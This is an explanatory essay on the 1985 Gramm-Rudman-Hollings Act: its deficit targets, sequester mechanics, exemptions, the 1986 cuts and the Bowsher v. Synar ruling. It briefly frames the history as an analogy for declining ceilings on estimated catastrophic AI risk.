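# The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit targets, 1985–1990, and what they suggest about declining AI risk ceilings

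## Why Congress wrote deficit targets into law in 1985

President Ronald Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, formally the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, on 12 December 1985. It is named after its three Senate sponsors, Republicans Phil Gramm of Texas and Warren Rudman of New Hampshire and Democrat Ernest Hollings of South Carolina. The act set a maximum federal deficit for each year from 1986 to 1991, falling to zero in the final year, and backed these limits with automatic spending cuts. Congress loosened the targets in 1987, and in 1990 it turned to limits on new spending and tax decisions.

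### Budget terms

The deficit is the amount by which federal spending exceeds federal revenue in one fiscal year, and the government borrows to cover it. A fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and takes the name of the year in which it ends, so fiscal 1986 began on 1 October 1985. Congress sets a debt limit, which caps the total the government may owe, and has to raise it whenever accumulated borrowing gets close to it.

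Spending can be measured as budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money, or as outlays, which are the payments that follow. In public housing, for example, outlays can take five years or more to add up to the budget authority (Poterba, Stockman and Schultze 1994, *Budget Policy*). The deficit is based on outlays, so canceling authority today may save only a little this year.

Congress sets discretionary spending, such as the budgets of most agencies, each year in appropriation acts. Direct spending is set by standing law. Social Security, the public pension program, pays everyone who qualifies until Congress changes the rules, so its cost can rise without a vote. The act itself, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 99-177* (1985), defines the deficit to include Social Security's taxes and benefits. The program ran a $9 billion surplus in fiscal 1985, which made the total deficit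 slightly smaller than the deficit in the rest of the government's accounts.

Nobody knows a year's deficit until the year is over, so budget-makers work from a baseline, a projection of revenue and spending that assumes current law continues. When politicians speak of a "cut", they usually mean a cut from the baseline, so a program's spending can be "cut" and still grow in dollars. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) makes projections for the President, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes them for Congress.

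Their numbers can be far apart. In early 1982 both offices forecast the next several deficits, and Poterba and colleagues set the forecasts beside the results:

| Fiscal year | CBO forecast, early 1982 | OMB forecast, early 1982 | Actual deficit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | $129 billion | $118 billion | $128 billion |
| 1983 | $176 billion | $107 billion | $208 billion |
| 1984 | $206 billion | $97 billion | $185 billion |
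| 1985 | $226 billion | $83 billion | $212 billion |

OMB assumed that Congress would enact budget cuts that nobody had yet specified. It also assumed that the economy would grow 5.2 percent in fiscal 1983, while CBO assumed 4.4 percent. Of OMB's $101 billion error for that year, $65 billion came from overestimating revenue. The two offices roughly agreed again a year later, but the episode shows a risk in any rule that depends on a projected deficit, because whoever makes the projection may have a stake in the result.

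### The deficits of 1982 to 1985

The federal deficit averaged about $61 billion over the five years before fiscal 1982. In 1982 it was $128 billion, or 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011). It reached $208 billion in 1983 and $212 billion, or 5.1 percent of GDP, in 1985. The country had run deficits of this size in wartime, but it was now at peace, and by 1984 the economy was growing well.

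A large tax cut was one cause of the growing deficit. The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 lowered income tax rates in three annual steps, and OMB later estimated that it reduced revenue by about $170 billion in fiscal 1985 alone, without accounting for changes in how people worked or invested. Military spending rose over the same years from 5.3 to 6.4 percent of gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP). A deep recession in 1982 cut tax receipts, and interest on the growing debt added to spending. The contribution of each factor is contested. Poterba and colleagues cite a 1989 study by the economist Lawrence Lindsey that attributes at most half of the increase to the tax changes.

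The recession explains only part of the deficit. Corrected for the business cycle, the deficit rose from 1.7 percent of GNP in calendar 1982 to 4.2 percent in 1985, while the uncorrected figure hardly changed. Tax and spending policy was widening the deficit about as much as the recovery was narrowing it. Congress raised taxes in 1982 and 1984, but the two laws together reversed less than half of the deficit increase built into the 1981 act.

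### Support for balance, opposition to the means

Voters disliked deficits but also opposed nearly every way of reducing them. In the Gallup polls that Poterba and colleagues collected, more than half of Americans favored a constitutional amendment requiring a balanced budget, and early in the decade nearly three-quarters did. Support for tax increases rarely passed 25 percent, and support for cutting entitlements, the programs that pay benefits to everyone who qualifies, rarely passed 10 percent. In April 1985, 18 percent favored higher taxes and 9 percent favored entitlement cuts. About 66 percent would have cut the military, the one large program Reagan was determined to expand.

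In August 1982 the Senate approved a balanced-budget amendment to the Constitution by 69 to 31, two votes more than the two-thirds it needed. The amendment would have required Congress to adopt a balanced budget before each fiscal year, with exceptions for war and for a 60 percent vote. Its sponsors defeated an exception for recessions, and economists objected that without one the government would have to cut spending or raise taxes in a slump. The House voted 236 to 187 in favor, nearly fifty votes short of two-thirds. The Senate was still considering the idea three years later. A Senate report on a new version, kept in a White House file at the Reagan Library, is dated 23 October 1985.

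Congress had also tried an ordinary statute, a 1978 law that forbade outlays above receipts from fiscal 1981 onward. The law had no enforcement mechanism, Congress ignored it, and the government ran a $79 billion deficit in fiscal 1981. In early 1983 the Reagan administration proposed a stronger measure, a tax increase that would take effect automatically if the deficit exceeded certain levels, but Congress never passed it.

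Gilmour (1990), in *Reconcilable Differences?*, a book on the congressional budget process, argues that agreement on actual spending cuts or tax increases was hard because balancing the budget was everyone's third priority. A cut hurts a particular group, which notices and organizes against it. His example is the subsidy to beekeepers, who are few and well represented, while the taxpayers who fund it hardly feel the cost. The cost of a deficit is spread so thinly across the population and over time that no group fights it as hard. The deficits of the mid-1980s also seemed harmless because they came with strong growth and low inflation.

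The budget fight of 1985 fits this account well. Reagan's proposal for fiscal 1986 combined deep domestic cuts with a 5.9 percent rise in defense spending after inflation, and still left a deficit of $180 billion. The Democratic House objected to cutting domestic programs while raising defense spending, and the Republican Senate thought the deficit was too high. Senate Republicans wrote a harsher plan that froze defense and canceled that year's cost-of-living increase in Social Security benefits. It passed only when Vice President George Bush broke a 49–49 tie, after a senator recovering from surgery came in on a stretcher to vote. The House passed a plan with equal savings that kept the Social Security increase and cut defense more deeply.

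On 25 June, negotiators from the two chambers gave up. Two days later the Senate side offered to consider taxes, and it briefly seemed possible that Republicans would agree to them in exchange for Social Security savings from the Democrats. Reagan and the Speaker of the House, Thomas O'Neill, ended that possibility at a White House reception, where they agreed on no tax increase, the Senate's higher figure for defense, and no cut in the Social Security increase. Each man protected what he cared about most, at the expense of a larger deficit. The Senate Republicans who had voted for an unpopular cut were furious, and their leader, Robert Dole, accused Reagan of "surrendering to the deficit".

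On 1 August the House and Senate agreed on a budget resolution, which is Congress's annual plan for spending and revenue. Budget Counsel's *§10. Budget Resolutions* records the votes as 309 to 119 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. The plan assumed a deficit of $171.9 billion, and Congress still had to pass $55.5 billion of savings to reach it. A budget resolution is a weak way to secure those savings. The Congressional Research Service explains that it restrains new bills but not spending that grows under existing law, and that members can enforce it only by raising a procedural objection on the House or Senate floor.

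### The debt-limit bill

When Congress came back from its August recess, it had to raise the debt limit to about $2.08 trillion. The limit had passed $1 trillion only three years before. The House had already approved the increase, because its rules treated a debt-limit bill as passed once Congress agreed on the budget resolution. The Senate still had to vote on the increase, which no senator wanted to do. It could not refuse for long, because the Treasury would run out of authority to borrow in the autumn.

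Gramm had introduced a similar bill in the House during the 1981–82 Congress, without success. On 25 September 1985 he, Rudman and Hollings offered their plan as an amendment to the debt-limit bill. No committee had held hearings on it. Within two weeks Dole had put forward his own version, and on 9 October the Senate adopted it by 75 to 24, with support from liberal Democrats such as Edward Kennedy. According to Gilmour, the Senate moved quickly because senators could explain a vote for $2 trillion of debt far more easily if the same bill promised to balance the budget.

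O'Neill and other House leaders disliked the plan, but they judged that they could not defeat it and set out to rewrite it. One dispute was over timing. The sponsors' version delayed the first automatic cuts until after the elections of November 1986, in which twenty-two Republican senators would be defending their seats. Politicians find it easier to vote for cuts that take effect after their next election. House Democrats wanted the cuts to arrive while the Republicans were campaigning. They argued that if balancing the budget was good, doing it sooner was better, and they won a first deadline in the spring of 1986.

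Negotiators announced a final text on 6 December. The House agreed to it by 271 to 154 and the Senate by 61 to 31 on 11 December. Reagan signed it the next day, eleven weeks after the three senators offered their amendment.

### A law to force other laws

The act set a deficit target for each year but cut no program and raised no tax, leaving Congress and the President to decide how to meet the targets. The actual savings were in a separate bill. Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 379*, an entry in a database of congressional roll calls, describes that bill as reducing the deficit by $74 billion over 1986–88 through spending cuts and added revenue. The Senate approved it by 78 to 1 on 19 December, a week after Reagan signed the targets, but it had not cleared Congress by the start of 1986.

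The sponsors expected the act to work by changing what happened when budget negotiations failed. Before 1985, if the President and Congress could not agree, the deficit stayed large, and everyone could accept that. Under the act, failure to agree would bring a sequester, in which the President would have to cancel a uniform percentage of spending in every program that was not exempt. Representative Dick Cheney, a Wyoming Republican, said the old budget talks had five items on the table: defense, domestic spending, Social Security, taxes and the deficit. Each side took its favorites off the table, so only the deficit was left to give way. The act would take the deficit off first. Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, said the aim was to make the cuts "so irrational, so ugly that it works as a club".

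Gramm gave the same account a quarter of a century later. "It was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester," he told the Senate Finance Committee in written testimony, *Gramm-Rudman as a Deficit Control Device* (Gramm, 2011). He said the threat was meant to force compromise and action. As a sponsor, he had reason to say this in hindsight, since the automatic cuts had a troubled history. But the statements from 1985 are consistent with his account, and Gilmour found no supporter who wanted to balance the budget by sequester.

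Supporters disagreed about what the threat of automatic cuts would produce. Democrats expected Reagan to accept higher taxes to protect his military buildup, while Republicans hoped Democrats would accept limits on entitlements to save domestic programs. Representative Jack Kemp, a champion of the 1981 tax cut, also expected the plan to lead to higher taxes and opposed it for that reason. Senator Bennett Johnston, a Louisiana Democrat, thought the whole theory was wrong. He argued that Reagan would have to back down on taxes or defense, the themes of his entire political career, to avoid the cuts, and that he would not do it. Johnston had identified a weakness in the plan, because the threat could move only a politician who feared the automatic cuts more than the concession, and nobody in 1985 knew whether Reagan did.

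Unlike the failed constitutional amendment, which would have bound later Congresses, the act was an ordinary statute that Congress and the President could change whenever they agreed to. Poterba and colleagues call deficit targets a weak restraint for this reason, but they also think a public number can make budget debates more disciplined, because the press and the opposition can compare each proposal with it.

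A declining AI risk ceiling would use the same design. It is a stated upper limit on the estimated probability of catastrophic harm from AI over a given period, and it falls on a schedule fixed in advance. The deficit targets are a useful comparison because Congress also set its numbers years ahead, for a quantity that it only partly controlled and had to forecast. Congress had the advantage that the Treasury could count each deficit once the year was over.

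## How the 1985 law was meant to work

The automatic cuts depended on a forecast that OMB and CBO made in August, before the fiscal year began, and not on the Treasury's final count of the deficit. If the forecast deficit was too far above the target, Congress had until the middle of October to pass savings of its own, and after that the President had to cancel spending. If the forecast was low enough, no cut followed, even if the actual deficit later exceeded the target.

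### The targets

As the U.S. Congress passed it, the act set a deficit target for each of six years. For the middle four years, a sequester began only when the forecast deficit exceeded a trigger set $10 billion above the target.

| Fiscal year | Target ($ billion) | Fall from the year before | Margin | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 0 | 171.9 |
| 1987 | 144 | 27.9 | 10 | 154 |
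| 1988 | 108 | 36 | 10 | 118 |
| 1989 | 72 | 36 | 10 | 82 |
| 1990 | 36 | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| 1991 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The 1986 figure came from the August budget resolution. According to Poterba and colleagues, it was also close to the midpoint between the levels in the House and Senate versions of the bill. From 1988 the targets fell by $36 billion a year, a little under 0.9 percent of 1985 GDP. They were fixed in dollars, with no adjustment for inflation or the state of the economy.

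The targets also applied to plans made earlier in the year. The President's January budget could not show a deficit above the target, and neither chamber could take up a budget resolution that exceeded it unless members waived the rule. A waiver took three-fifths of all members in the Senate. In the House, it took three-fifths of those voting when the resolution came back in its final form. A plan could still meet the target on paper by assuming savings that never arrived, and the automatic cuts were supposed to deal with that problem.

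### From August to October

For fiscal 1987 and later years, the act set this timetable:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 15 August | OMB and CBO take the laws in force on this day as the basis for their forecast |
| 20 August | The two offices send the Comptroller General a joint report with the forecast deficit, any excess over the target, and the cut that each account would need |
| 25 August | The Comptroller General reviews the report and sends his own to the President and Congress |
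| 1 September | If the excess is larger than the margin, the President issues an initial order |
| 1 October | The fiscal year begins, and agencies hold back the money named in the order |
| 5 October | OMB and CBO revise their report to include new laws and regulations |
| 10 October | The Comptroller General revises his |
| 15 October | The President issues a final order, which cancels the money permanently |
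| 15 November | The Comptroller General reports on whether the order followed the law |

Fiscal 1986 was already under way when Reagan signed the act, so it had its own dates in the first months of 1986.

The two offices had to build the August forecast by rules in the statute. They assumed that tax and benefit laws would continue and that temporary provisions would expire on schedule, with exceptions for farm price supports and certain excise taxes. If Congress had not yet passed an agency's appropriation, they assumed the agency would get the same number of dollars as the year before. This last rule mattered a great deal because much of the appropriations work was unfinished in August. In 1988, twelve annual appropriations bills became law between 15 August and 1 October, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Final Sequester Report, Fiscal Year 1989* (1988). The rule also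 made the August deficit forecast too low if Congress later gave agencies enough to keep up with inflation, and the excess over the target then grew in the October revision.

When OMB and CBO could not settle a disagreement about the economy or about how fast agencies would spend, the act required them to average their figures and publish both originals. An office that wanted to lower the joint forecast by $1 billion therefore had to lower its own by $2 billion. Averaging reduced the effect of a bias in one office, but it did not help when both offices were wrong in the same direction, as they had been in early 1982 about the fiscal 1983 deficit. An August forecast would usually be more accurate than one made early in the year, since it came only weeks before the fiscal year began.

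The Comptroller General, who headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, set the final figures in his report. He had to give "due regard" to the work of the two offices and explain any departure from it. The President then had to copy the figures into his order without recalculating them. The act also barred the courts from reviewing the Comptroller General's economic data and assumptions. These rules were meant to make the cut inevitable once the forecast was in. The Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role in July 1986, and the 1987 amendments gave the decision to OMB.

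In the roughly seven weeks between the Comptroller General's first report and the final order, Congress could pass spending cuts or tax increases, which would be included in the October revision. The President could send Congress an alternative plan with his September order. Even after the final order, the Senate Budget Committee could propose replacing some of the cuts with other savings at least as large, and the act limited debate on that proposal to ten hours.

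### The size of the cut

The excess was the forecast deficit minus the target. If it was larger than the margin, half of it had to be cut from defense and half from everything else. Defense made up only 26 percent of outlays in fiscal 1989, so its share of the cuts was nearly twice its share of outlays.

The percentage cut on each side came from a simple division:

**Defense cut** = (excess ÷ 2) ÷ defense outlays open to uniform cuts

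**Nondefense cut** = (excess ÷ 2 − savings from programs with limited cuts) ÷ other nondefense outlays open to uniform cuts

Suppose that the forecast deficit for fiscal 1989 had been $20 billion over the target. In its final report for that year, the Office of Management and Budget counted $107.6 billion of defense outlays and $108.0 billion of nondefense outlays that could be cut by a uniform percentage. Each category would have had to be cut by $10 billion. For defense, 10 divided by 107.6 gives a cut of 9.3 percent. The nondefense cut would also have been 9.3 percent if no other program had contributed.

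Some nondefense programs could be cut, but only up to a limit. The act capped cuts to Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, at 1 percent in fiscal 1986 and 2 percent in later years. The same caps applied to veterans' medical care, community and migrant health centers, and Indian health services. The Medicare cut reduced payments to hospitals and doctors, and doctors who had agreed to accept Medicare's rate could not bill patients for the difference. The cap was a middle course, since the House bill had exempted Medicare altogether. Student loans, foster care and adoption assistance had separate formulas.

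Together these programs accounted for $108.9 billion of outlays in fiscal 1989. A 2 percent cut to all of them would have saved about $2.2 billion, and the uniform cut had to supply the rest:

| | Defense | Nondefense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the excess | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Savings from limited programs | – | $2.2 billion |
| Still to save | $10.0 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Outlays open to a uniform cut | $107.6 billion | $108.0 billion |
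| Uniform cut | 9.3 percent | 7.2 percent |

The cuts to the limited programs lowered the rate for other nondefense programs by about two percentage points. But if the limited programs had taken the same cut as the others, the nondefense rate would have been only about 4.6 percent, so the limits raised it by more than half.

The $2.2 billion in savings is probably too high. In October 1987 CBO analyzed a $23 billion sequester that was then possible for fiscal 1988, with half the cuts to come from defense and half from nondefense programs. Medicare cuts would have saved $1.39 billion and cuts to other health programs $178 million. A few smaller items brought the total to about $1.6 billion. The remaining savings would have required uniform cuts of 10.4 percent for defense and 8.7 percent for nondefense programs. The yield was probably low partly because the Medicare cut applied to care given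 while the order was in effect, and some of the year's payments were for earlier care. With savings of $1.6 billion instead of $2.2 billion, the nondefense cut in the fiscal 1989 example rises to 7.8 percent.

Farm programs, by contrast, reduce the required percentage cut. A cut to one year's crop contracts may not save money until the next year, and the act allowed some of those later savings to count toward the first year's requirement. OMB estimated that $6.0 billion of fiscal 1990 farm outlays would have been subject to a fiscal 1989 sequester. Adding that amount to the nondefense base lowers the cut from 7.2 percent to 6.9 percent.

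The example leaves out a step in the original act. Before any uniform cut, a sequester would cancel or reduce that year's cost-of-living increases in federal civilian and military pensions and some smaller benefits. Half of the pension savings counted toward the defense share and half toward the nondefense share. By fiscal 1989 OMB was listing federal retirement among the exempt programs.

### Cutting authority to save outlays

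Because a sequester cancels budget authority, it has to cancel more than it saves in the same year. *Origins of the Sequester*, a history by the Bipartisan Policy Center, gives the example of a $10 billion aircraft carrier for which the Navy pays $4 billion in the first year. The 9.3 percent cut would cancel $930 million of the carrier's budget authority but lower the first year's deficit by only $372 million.

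Across the whole budget, the government had to cancel $24.3 billion of budget authority to save $11.7 billion of outlays in fiscal 1986. For fiscal 1989, CBO calculated that saving $15.8 billion of outlays would require canceling $47.5 billion of budgetary resources, a category that also includes items such as new loans. At that ratio, eliminating the hypothetical $20 billion excess would have required canceling about $60 billion. Much of the remaining saving would have come in later years and helped with those years' targets. But agencies would have felt the loss of authority at once, because they could not have signed the contracts it was meant to pay for.

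Within each side, every program, project and activity had to be cut by the same percentage. An agency could not protect its most useful project by giving up a weaker one, and the President could not use the order to abolish a program. The Senate bill had given him more flexibility, but the final compromise removed it.

For fiscal 1986 the act let the President spare military personnel accounts and make up the difference from other defense spending. The amended law gave him this option again, and the $107.6 billion in the example assumes he would use it. In CBO's 1987 calculation, the option removed $71.2 billion of pay and related costs from the base, so saving $11.5 billion required a 10.4 percent cut to what remained, instead of about 6.3 percent across the whole base.

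### Exempt programs

Most federal spending was safe from a sequester. The Office of Management and Budget divided the outlays expected for fiscal 1989 as follows:

| Treatment in a sequester | Outlays ($ billion) | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt | 793.2 | 70.9 percent |
| Limited or special cuts | 110.2 | 9.8 percent |
| Uniform cut, defense | 107.6 | 9.6 percent |
| Uniform cut, nondefense | 108.0 | 9.7 percent |

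The largest exempt items were Social Security, at $230.6 billion, and interest on the debt, at $157.6 billion. Programs for people with low incomes, including food stamps and Medicaid, came to $75.6 billion. A large part of the defense budget was exempt too, mostly military personnel and money the Pentagon had already committed under contracts. These figures are for the amended law, but most of the exemptions come from the 1985 text. That text lists even small items, such as the salaries of the President and federal judges and compensation for former prisoners of war.

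Some of these exemptions were hard to avoid. A government that skips its interest payments is in default, and one that cancels money already owed to a contractor may lose in court. Exempting Social Security and the low-income programs was a political choice. Each exemption meant that the same total had to be cut from a smaller base. In the example, if the $10 billion cut on each side had been spread over all of that side's outlays, defense would have lost 3.4 percent instead of 9.3 percent, and nondefense programs 1.2 percent instead of 7.2 percent.

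The Congressional Research Service reports the argument that the exemptions also gave advocates of exempt programs less incentive to negotiate, because a sequester could not cut those programs. This was a serious problem for a law meant to frighten people into a deal. A sequester did not raise taxes or cut Social Security, so the people who cared most about preventing either could let the talks fail without being directly harmed.

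Medicare's defenders had something to lose from a sequester, but the loss did not grow with the size of the excess deficit. Medicare and the other limited programs took their full 2 percent cut before the uniform cut was calculated. Because of the $10 billion margin, any sequester would require at least $5 billion from nondefense programs, which was more than the limited programs could supply. Medicare would therefore lose 2 percent whether the excess was $12 billion or $100 billion.

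On the other hand, the exemptions meant that a sequester would cut much deeper into the programs that remained, which included defense and many of the domestic programs that Democrats wanted to protect. Each side had something at risk, as the sponsors needed. But the exemptions didn't make it any easier to concede on taxes or Social Security, and if a threatened cut is severe enough, both sides have a reason to change the law instead.

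A sequester also made no allowance for savings that Congress had already made in an exposed program, as the Congressional Research Service points out. For example, Congress might trim one $10 billion program to $9 billion while another grows from $10 billion to $11 billion. If the rest of the budget misses the target and a 9.3 percent sequester follows, the trimmed program ends with about $8.2 billion and the other with about $10 billion. A committee that cut early had no assurance that other committees would do the same, and its program would still take the uniform cut if a sequester came.

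### The $10 billion margin

OMB described the $10 billion as a margin of error. Some allowance for error made sense, because forecasts miss by much more than that, as they did in 1982, and sending orders to every agency over an excess of $100 million would be odd. But once the forecast deficit exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, the President had to eliminate the whole excess, including the first $10 billion.

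For fiscal 1987, with a target of $144 billion and a trigger of $154 billion, the rule worked like this:

| Forecast deficit ($ billion) | Excess over target | Required cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 154.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 154.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 164.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

In a budget of about a trillion dollars, a $100 million change in the deficit forecast decided whether the government cut $10.1 billion or nothing. The October revision had to calculate the cuts the same way as the August report, so Congress could cancel the sequester just by bringing the forecast back down to the trigger.

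This meant that Congress could end up with a larger deficit by saving more. Suppose that the August excess is $30 billion. If Congress saves $19 billion, the excess falls to $11 billion, and a sequester removes all of it. If Congress saves $20 billion, the excess falls to exactly $10 billion, and there is no sequester. The deficit is then $10 billion larger than in the first case, although Congress saved $1 billion more.

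In the middle years, therefore, a Congress that wanted to avoid automatic cuts only had to bring the projected deficit down to the trigger, which was $10 billion above the published target. This made the trigger the effective limit. The rule also made small changes in the forecast more valuable. A slightly higher estimate of growth, or a slightly slower estimate of Pentagon spending, could lower the projected deficit as much as a law that cut a real program, and nobody would have to vote for it. The danger was greatest when the forecast was near the trigger, as in October 1988, when the OMB and CBO estimates fell on opposite sides of it.

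Congress could have avoided the jump by requiring cuts only down to the trigger, so that a forecast $100 million above it would have required $100 million in cuts. The trigger would then have been the openly stated limit. Congress could also have allowed no margin, as it did for fiscal 1986 and 1991, so that small forecast errors would have produced small cuts. Under either rule, the incentive to shade a forecast by a few hundred million dollars would have been much weaker.

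### The August snapshot

The October report could take account of new laws and regulations, but it had to use the same economic and technical assumptions as the August report. If interest rates jumped in September, the estimate of the excess deficit did not change. This helped Congress, because the estimate did not shift with the economic forecast during negotiations. It also meant that the October cut could be too large or too small for the deficit that forecasters expected by then.

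The act had no further automatic step after 15 October, so Congress could pass a new spending bill in the spring without causing another sequester that year. GAO's *Deficit Reductions for Fiscal Year 1989* (1988), a review of how the amended law had worked that year, listed the failure to deal with such late legislation as one concern. The Comptroller General's November report checked whether the President's order followed the rules, not whether the deficit was on course. If the deficit exceeded the target at the end of the year, nobody had to make up the difference, and the excess was not added to the next year's cuts.

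Because the test covered a single year, one-time savings also counted in full. The Congressional Research Service gives asset sales as an example. Selling $5 billion of assets lowers the forecast deficit by $5 billion, as would a program cut of the same size. But the program cut can save money again the next year, while the government can't sell the same asset again and loses any income it produced. After the asset sale, with the target falling by $36 billion and nothing else changing, Congress would have to find $41 billion to keep up.

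Changing the date of a payment was easier still. Poterba and colleagues mention postponing spending to the first day of the next fiscal year and collecting revenue early. Moving a $3 billion payment from 30 September to 1 October lowers the deficit for the year that is ending by $3 billion and raises the next year's by the same amount. The government saves only a day's interest. When the deficit target is falling, the move adds to the deficit in a year when the limit will be harder to meet, although the members of Congress who make it may expect the law to have changed by then.

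### War and weak growth

The act had two escape clauses. One suspended the limits on budget plans and the sequester procedure while a declaration of war by Congress was in effect, with no further vote needed. But the United States had fought in Korea and Vietnam without declaring war, and a similar conflict would have left the targets in force, however much it cost.

The clause for a weak economy required Congress to act. The director of CBO had to notify Congress if either of these things happened:

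- CBO or OMB projected or estimated that the economy would shrink in two consecutive quarters, within a period running from the previous quarter to four quarters ahead.
- The Commerce Department reported growth below 1 percent, after inflation, in each of the two most recent quarters.

A forecast from either office required the majority leader in each chamber to introduce a resolution suspending the deficit limits for the rest of the current fiscal year, the following fiscal year, or both. The budget committees had five days to report the resolution, the full chambers had five more to vote, and nobody could amend it. It needed the President's signature, and it could not undo a final sequester order he had already issued.

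The suspension provision answered part of the economists' objection to the 1982 balanced-budget amendment, but it did not cover an economy that was merely slow. Growth of 1.5 percent for a year would depress tax receipts and raise the forecast deficit, and the act would then require larger cuts with no suspension available. The provision also did not cover the period after a recession, when growth has returned but unemployment is still high and revenue has not recovered. Under a fixed schedule, the target would keep falling during a suspension, and Congress would have to meet the lower target once the suspension ended.

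## Fiscal 1986: the first automatic cut and the Supreme Court ruling

President Reagan ordered the first sequester on 1 February 1986, seven weeks after he signed the law. The order was meant to cut outlays by $11.7 billion, and it took effect on 1 March, five months into the fiscal year. In July the Supreme Court ruled that the procedure behind the order was unconstitutional. Congress then voted to keep the cuts.

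### An $11.7 billion cut

The Comptroller General, Charles Bowsher, sent his figures to the President on 21 January. In GAO's *Budget Reductions for FY 1986* (1986), he estimated revenue of $776.0 billion and outlays of $996.5 billion, for a deficit of $220.5 billion, which was $48.6 billion above the target. Miller (1989), in *Gramm-Rudman-Hollings' Hold on Budget Policy*, explains that the gap arose because Congress had not acted on the budget resolution behind the target.

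The act required only $11.7 billion in cuts, because it capped the first year's sequester at that amount. According to GAO, any deficit above $191.9 billion, which was $20 billion over the target, required the maximum cut. The cap looks like an annual limit of $20 billion scaled down to the seven months of the fiscal year left on 1 March, since seven-twelfths of $20 billion is $11.7 billion. Without the cap, the uniform cuts would have taken more than a fifth of the outlays subject to them, in both defense and nondefense programs, from agencies that had already been spending for five months.

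The cap also meant that Bowsher didn't have to choose an economic forecast. He concluded that the deficit would be at least $191.9 billion under any reasonable assumptions, so the cut would be the same whichever he chose. The first sequester therefore didn't test whether OMB, CBO and GAO could agree on a deficit estimate when it would affect the size of the cut.

The $11.7 billion was divided like this:

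| | Defense ($ billion) | Nondefense ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the required saving | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| Saved by suspending automatic benefit increases | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Saved from programs with limited or special cuts | – | 0.40 |
| Left for the uniform cut | 5.35 | 4.91 |
| Uniform cut | 4.9 percent | 4.3 percent |

Reagan used his option to spare military personnel, which took about $61.3 billion out of the defense base. The report Bowsher received from OMB and CBO left out $6.3 billion in uncommitted money that Congress had given the Pentagon in earlier years. Bowsher found no legal basis for exempting this money and put it back, which raised the amount the Pentagon lost by $309 million. He also ruled that a federal payment toward the Washington subway's interest costs was exempt, settling a disagreement between the two offices. Bowsher's changes did not alter the percentages.

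Miller calls the result "a sizable cut for half a fiscal year", but agencies managed it without much trouble. GAO's *The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985* (1986) summarizes testimony from that June, in which the office reported that agencies had postponed purchases, frozen hiring and restricted travel and training, with little disruption to public services. The office also warned that no cap would apply in fiscal 1987. The capped cut was too mild to serve the purpose of a sequester, which was to frighten both parties into a deal.

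### Checking the order

GAO's *Compliance Report for FY 1986* (1986), dated 31 March, found that the President's order cut the right amount from every budget account, as the law required.

Agencies had more trouble applying the cuts below the account level. The order had to cut every "program, project, and activity" within an account by the same percentage. But Congress had defined the phrase separately for each of thirteen groups of appropriations, mostly by referring to items named in laws and committee reports, and GAO found "widespread confusion" about what counted. Two farm agencies were supposed to list cuts for each state and county office but did not. Many agencies did not know whether a limit on entertainment expenses was a separate "activity" that needed its own cut. The Army Corps of Engineers left out projects that appeared in committee reports but had since been dropped.

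Where an agency had not followed the definitions, GAO often could not verify the amounts for individual projects. It did find uneven percentages in a very small number of accounts, in some cases because the agency had already spent the money. GAO was lenient overall, concluding that most agencies had made a serious effort and that the goals of the rules were "substantially fulfilled". That seems fair for a first attempt with small cuts. With larger cuts, agencies would have had more reason to exploit the vague definitions, and GAO would have had the same trouble catching them.

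### How the law was obeyed and the target missed

The actual deficit for fiscal 1986 was $221.2 billion, according to Poterba and colleagues. That was $49.3 billion above the target and about $9 billion more than the previous year's deficit.

The law permitted most of the miss from the start. The January estimate put the excess at $48.6 billion, and the cap allowed the sequester to remove only $11.7 billion of it, or 24 percent, leaving $36.9 billion. If the January estimate had been right and the cuts had saved the intended amount, the deficit would have been $208.8 billion. It was $12.4 billion higher, a difference larger than the intended saving.

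By July, the Los Angeles Times' *House Reaffirms ’86 Spending Cutbacks High Court Rejected* reported an expected deficit of about $220 billion, even with the cuts in place. This later slippage broke no rule either, because the act required nothing more once the President had issued his order.

So in its first year the law worked as a requirement to cut $11.7 billion, and the $171.9 billion target mattered only because the estimate was above it. The deficit would presumably have been even larger without the cuts. But judging the law by whether officials complied with it would have led to a very different verdict from judging it by the deficit.

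### Bowsher v. Synar

Within hours of the signing, Representative Mike Synar, an Oklahoma Democrat who had voted against the act, asked a court to declare it unconstitutional. Eleven other members of Congress later joined him. The National Treasury Employees Union, which represented federal workers, brought a nearly identical suit because the act had suspended cost-of-living increases in its members' benefits. Reagan himself objected in his signing statement to the Comptroller General's authority over the President, and his administration's lawyers later argued against that provision in court.

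A panel of three federal judges ruled for the challengers, but the cuts went ahead while the case was on appeal. On 7 July the Supreme Court agreed with the panel by seven votes to two in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote the opinion for five of the seven.

Congress had picked the Comptroller General largely because the House did not trust OMB. The lower court called his role a "carefully considered protection" against what the House saw as OMB's bias toward the President, and doubted that the automatic cuts would have passed without his role. Representative Richard Gephardt, a Missouri Democrat, had described the arrangement as a wall meant to keep both the President and Congress away from the decisions.

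Burger objected that Congress could remove the Comptroller General. He argued that the Constitution lets Congress make laws but not carry them out, and that after passing a law, Congress can control how officials apply it only by passing another. Because officials tend to obey whoever can remove them, Burger concluded that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who carries out the laws, except through impeachment. A 1921 statute let Congress dismiss the Comptroller General by joint resolution for causes including inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. Burger thought these terms were broad enough to cover almost any decision that Congress disliked.

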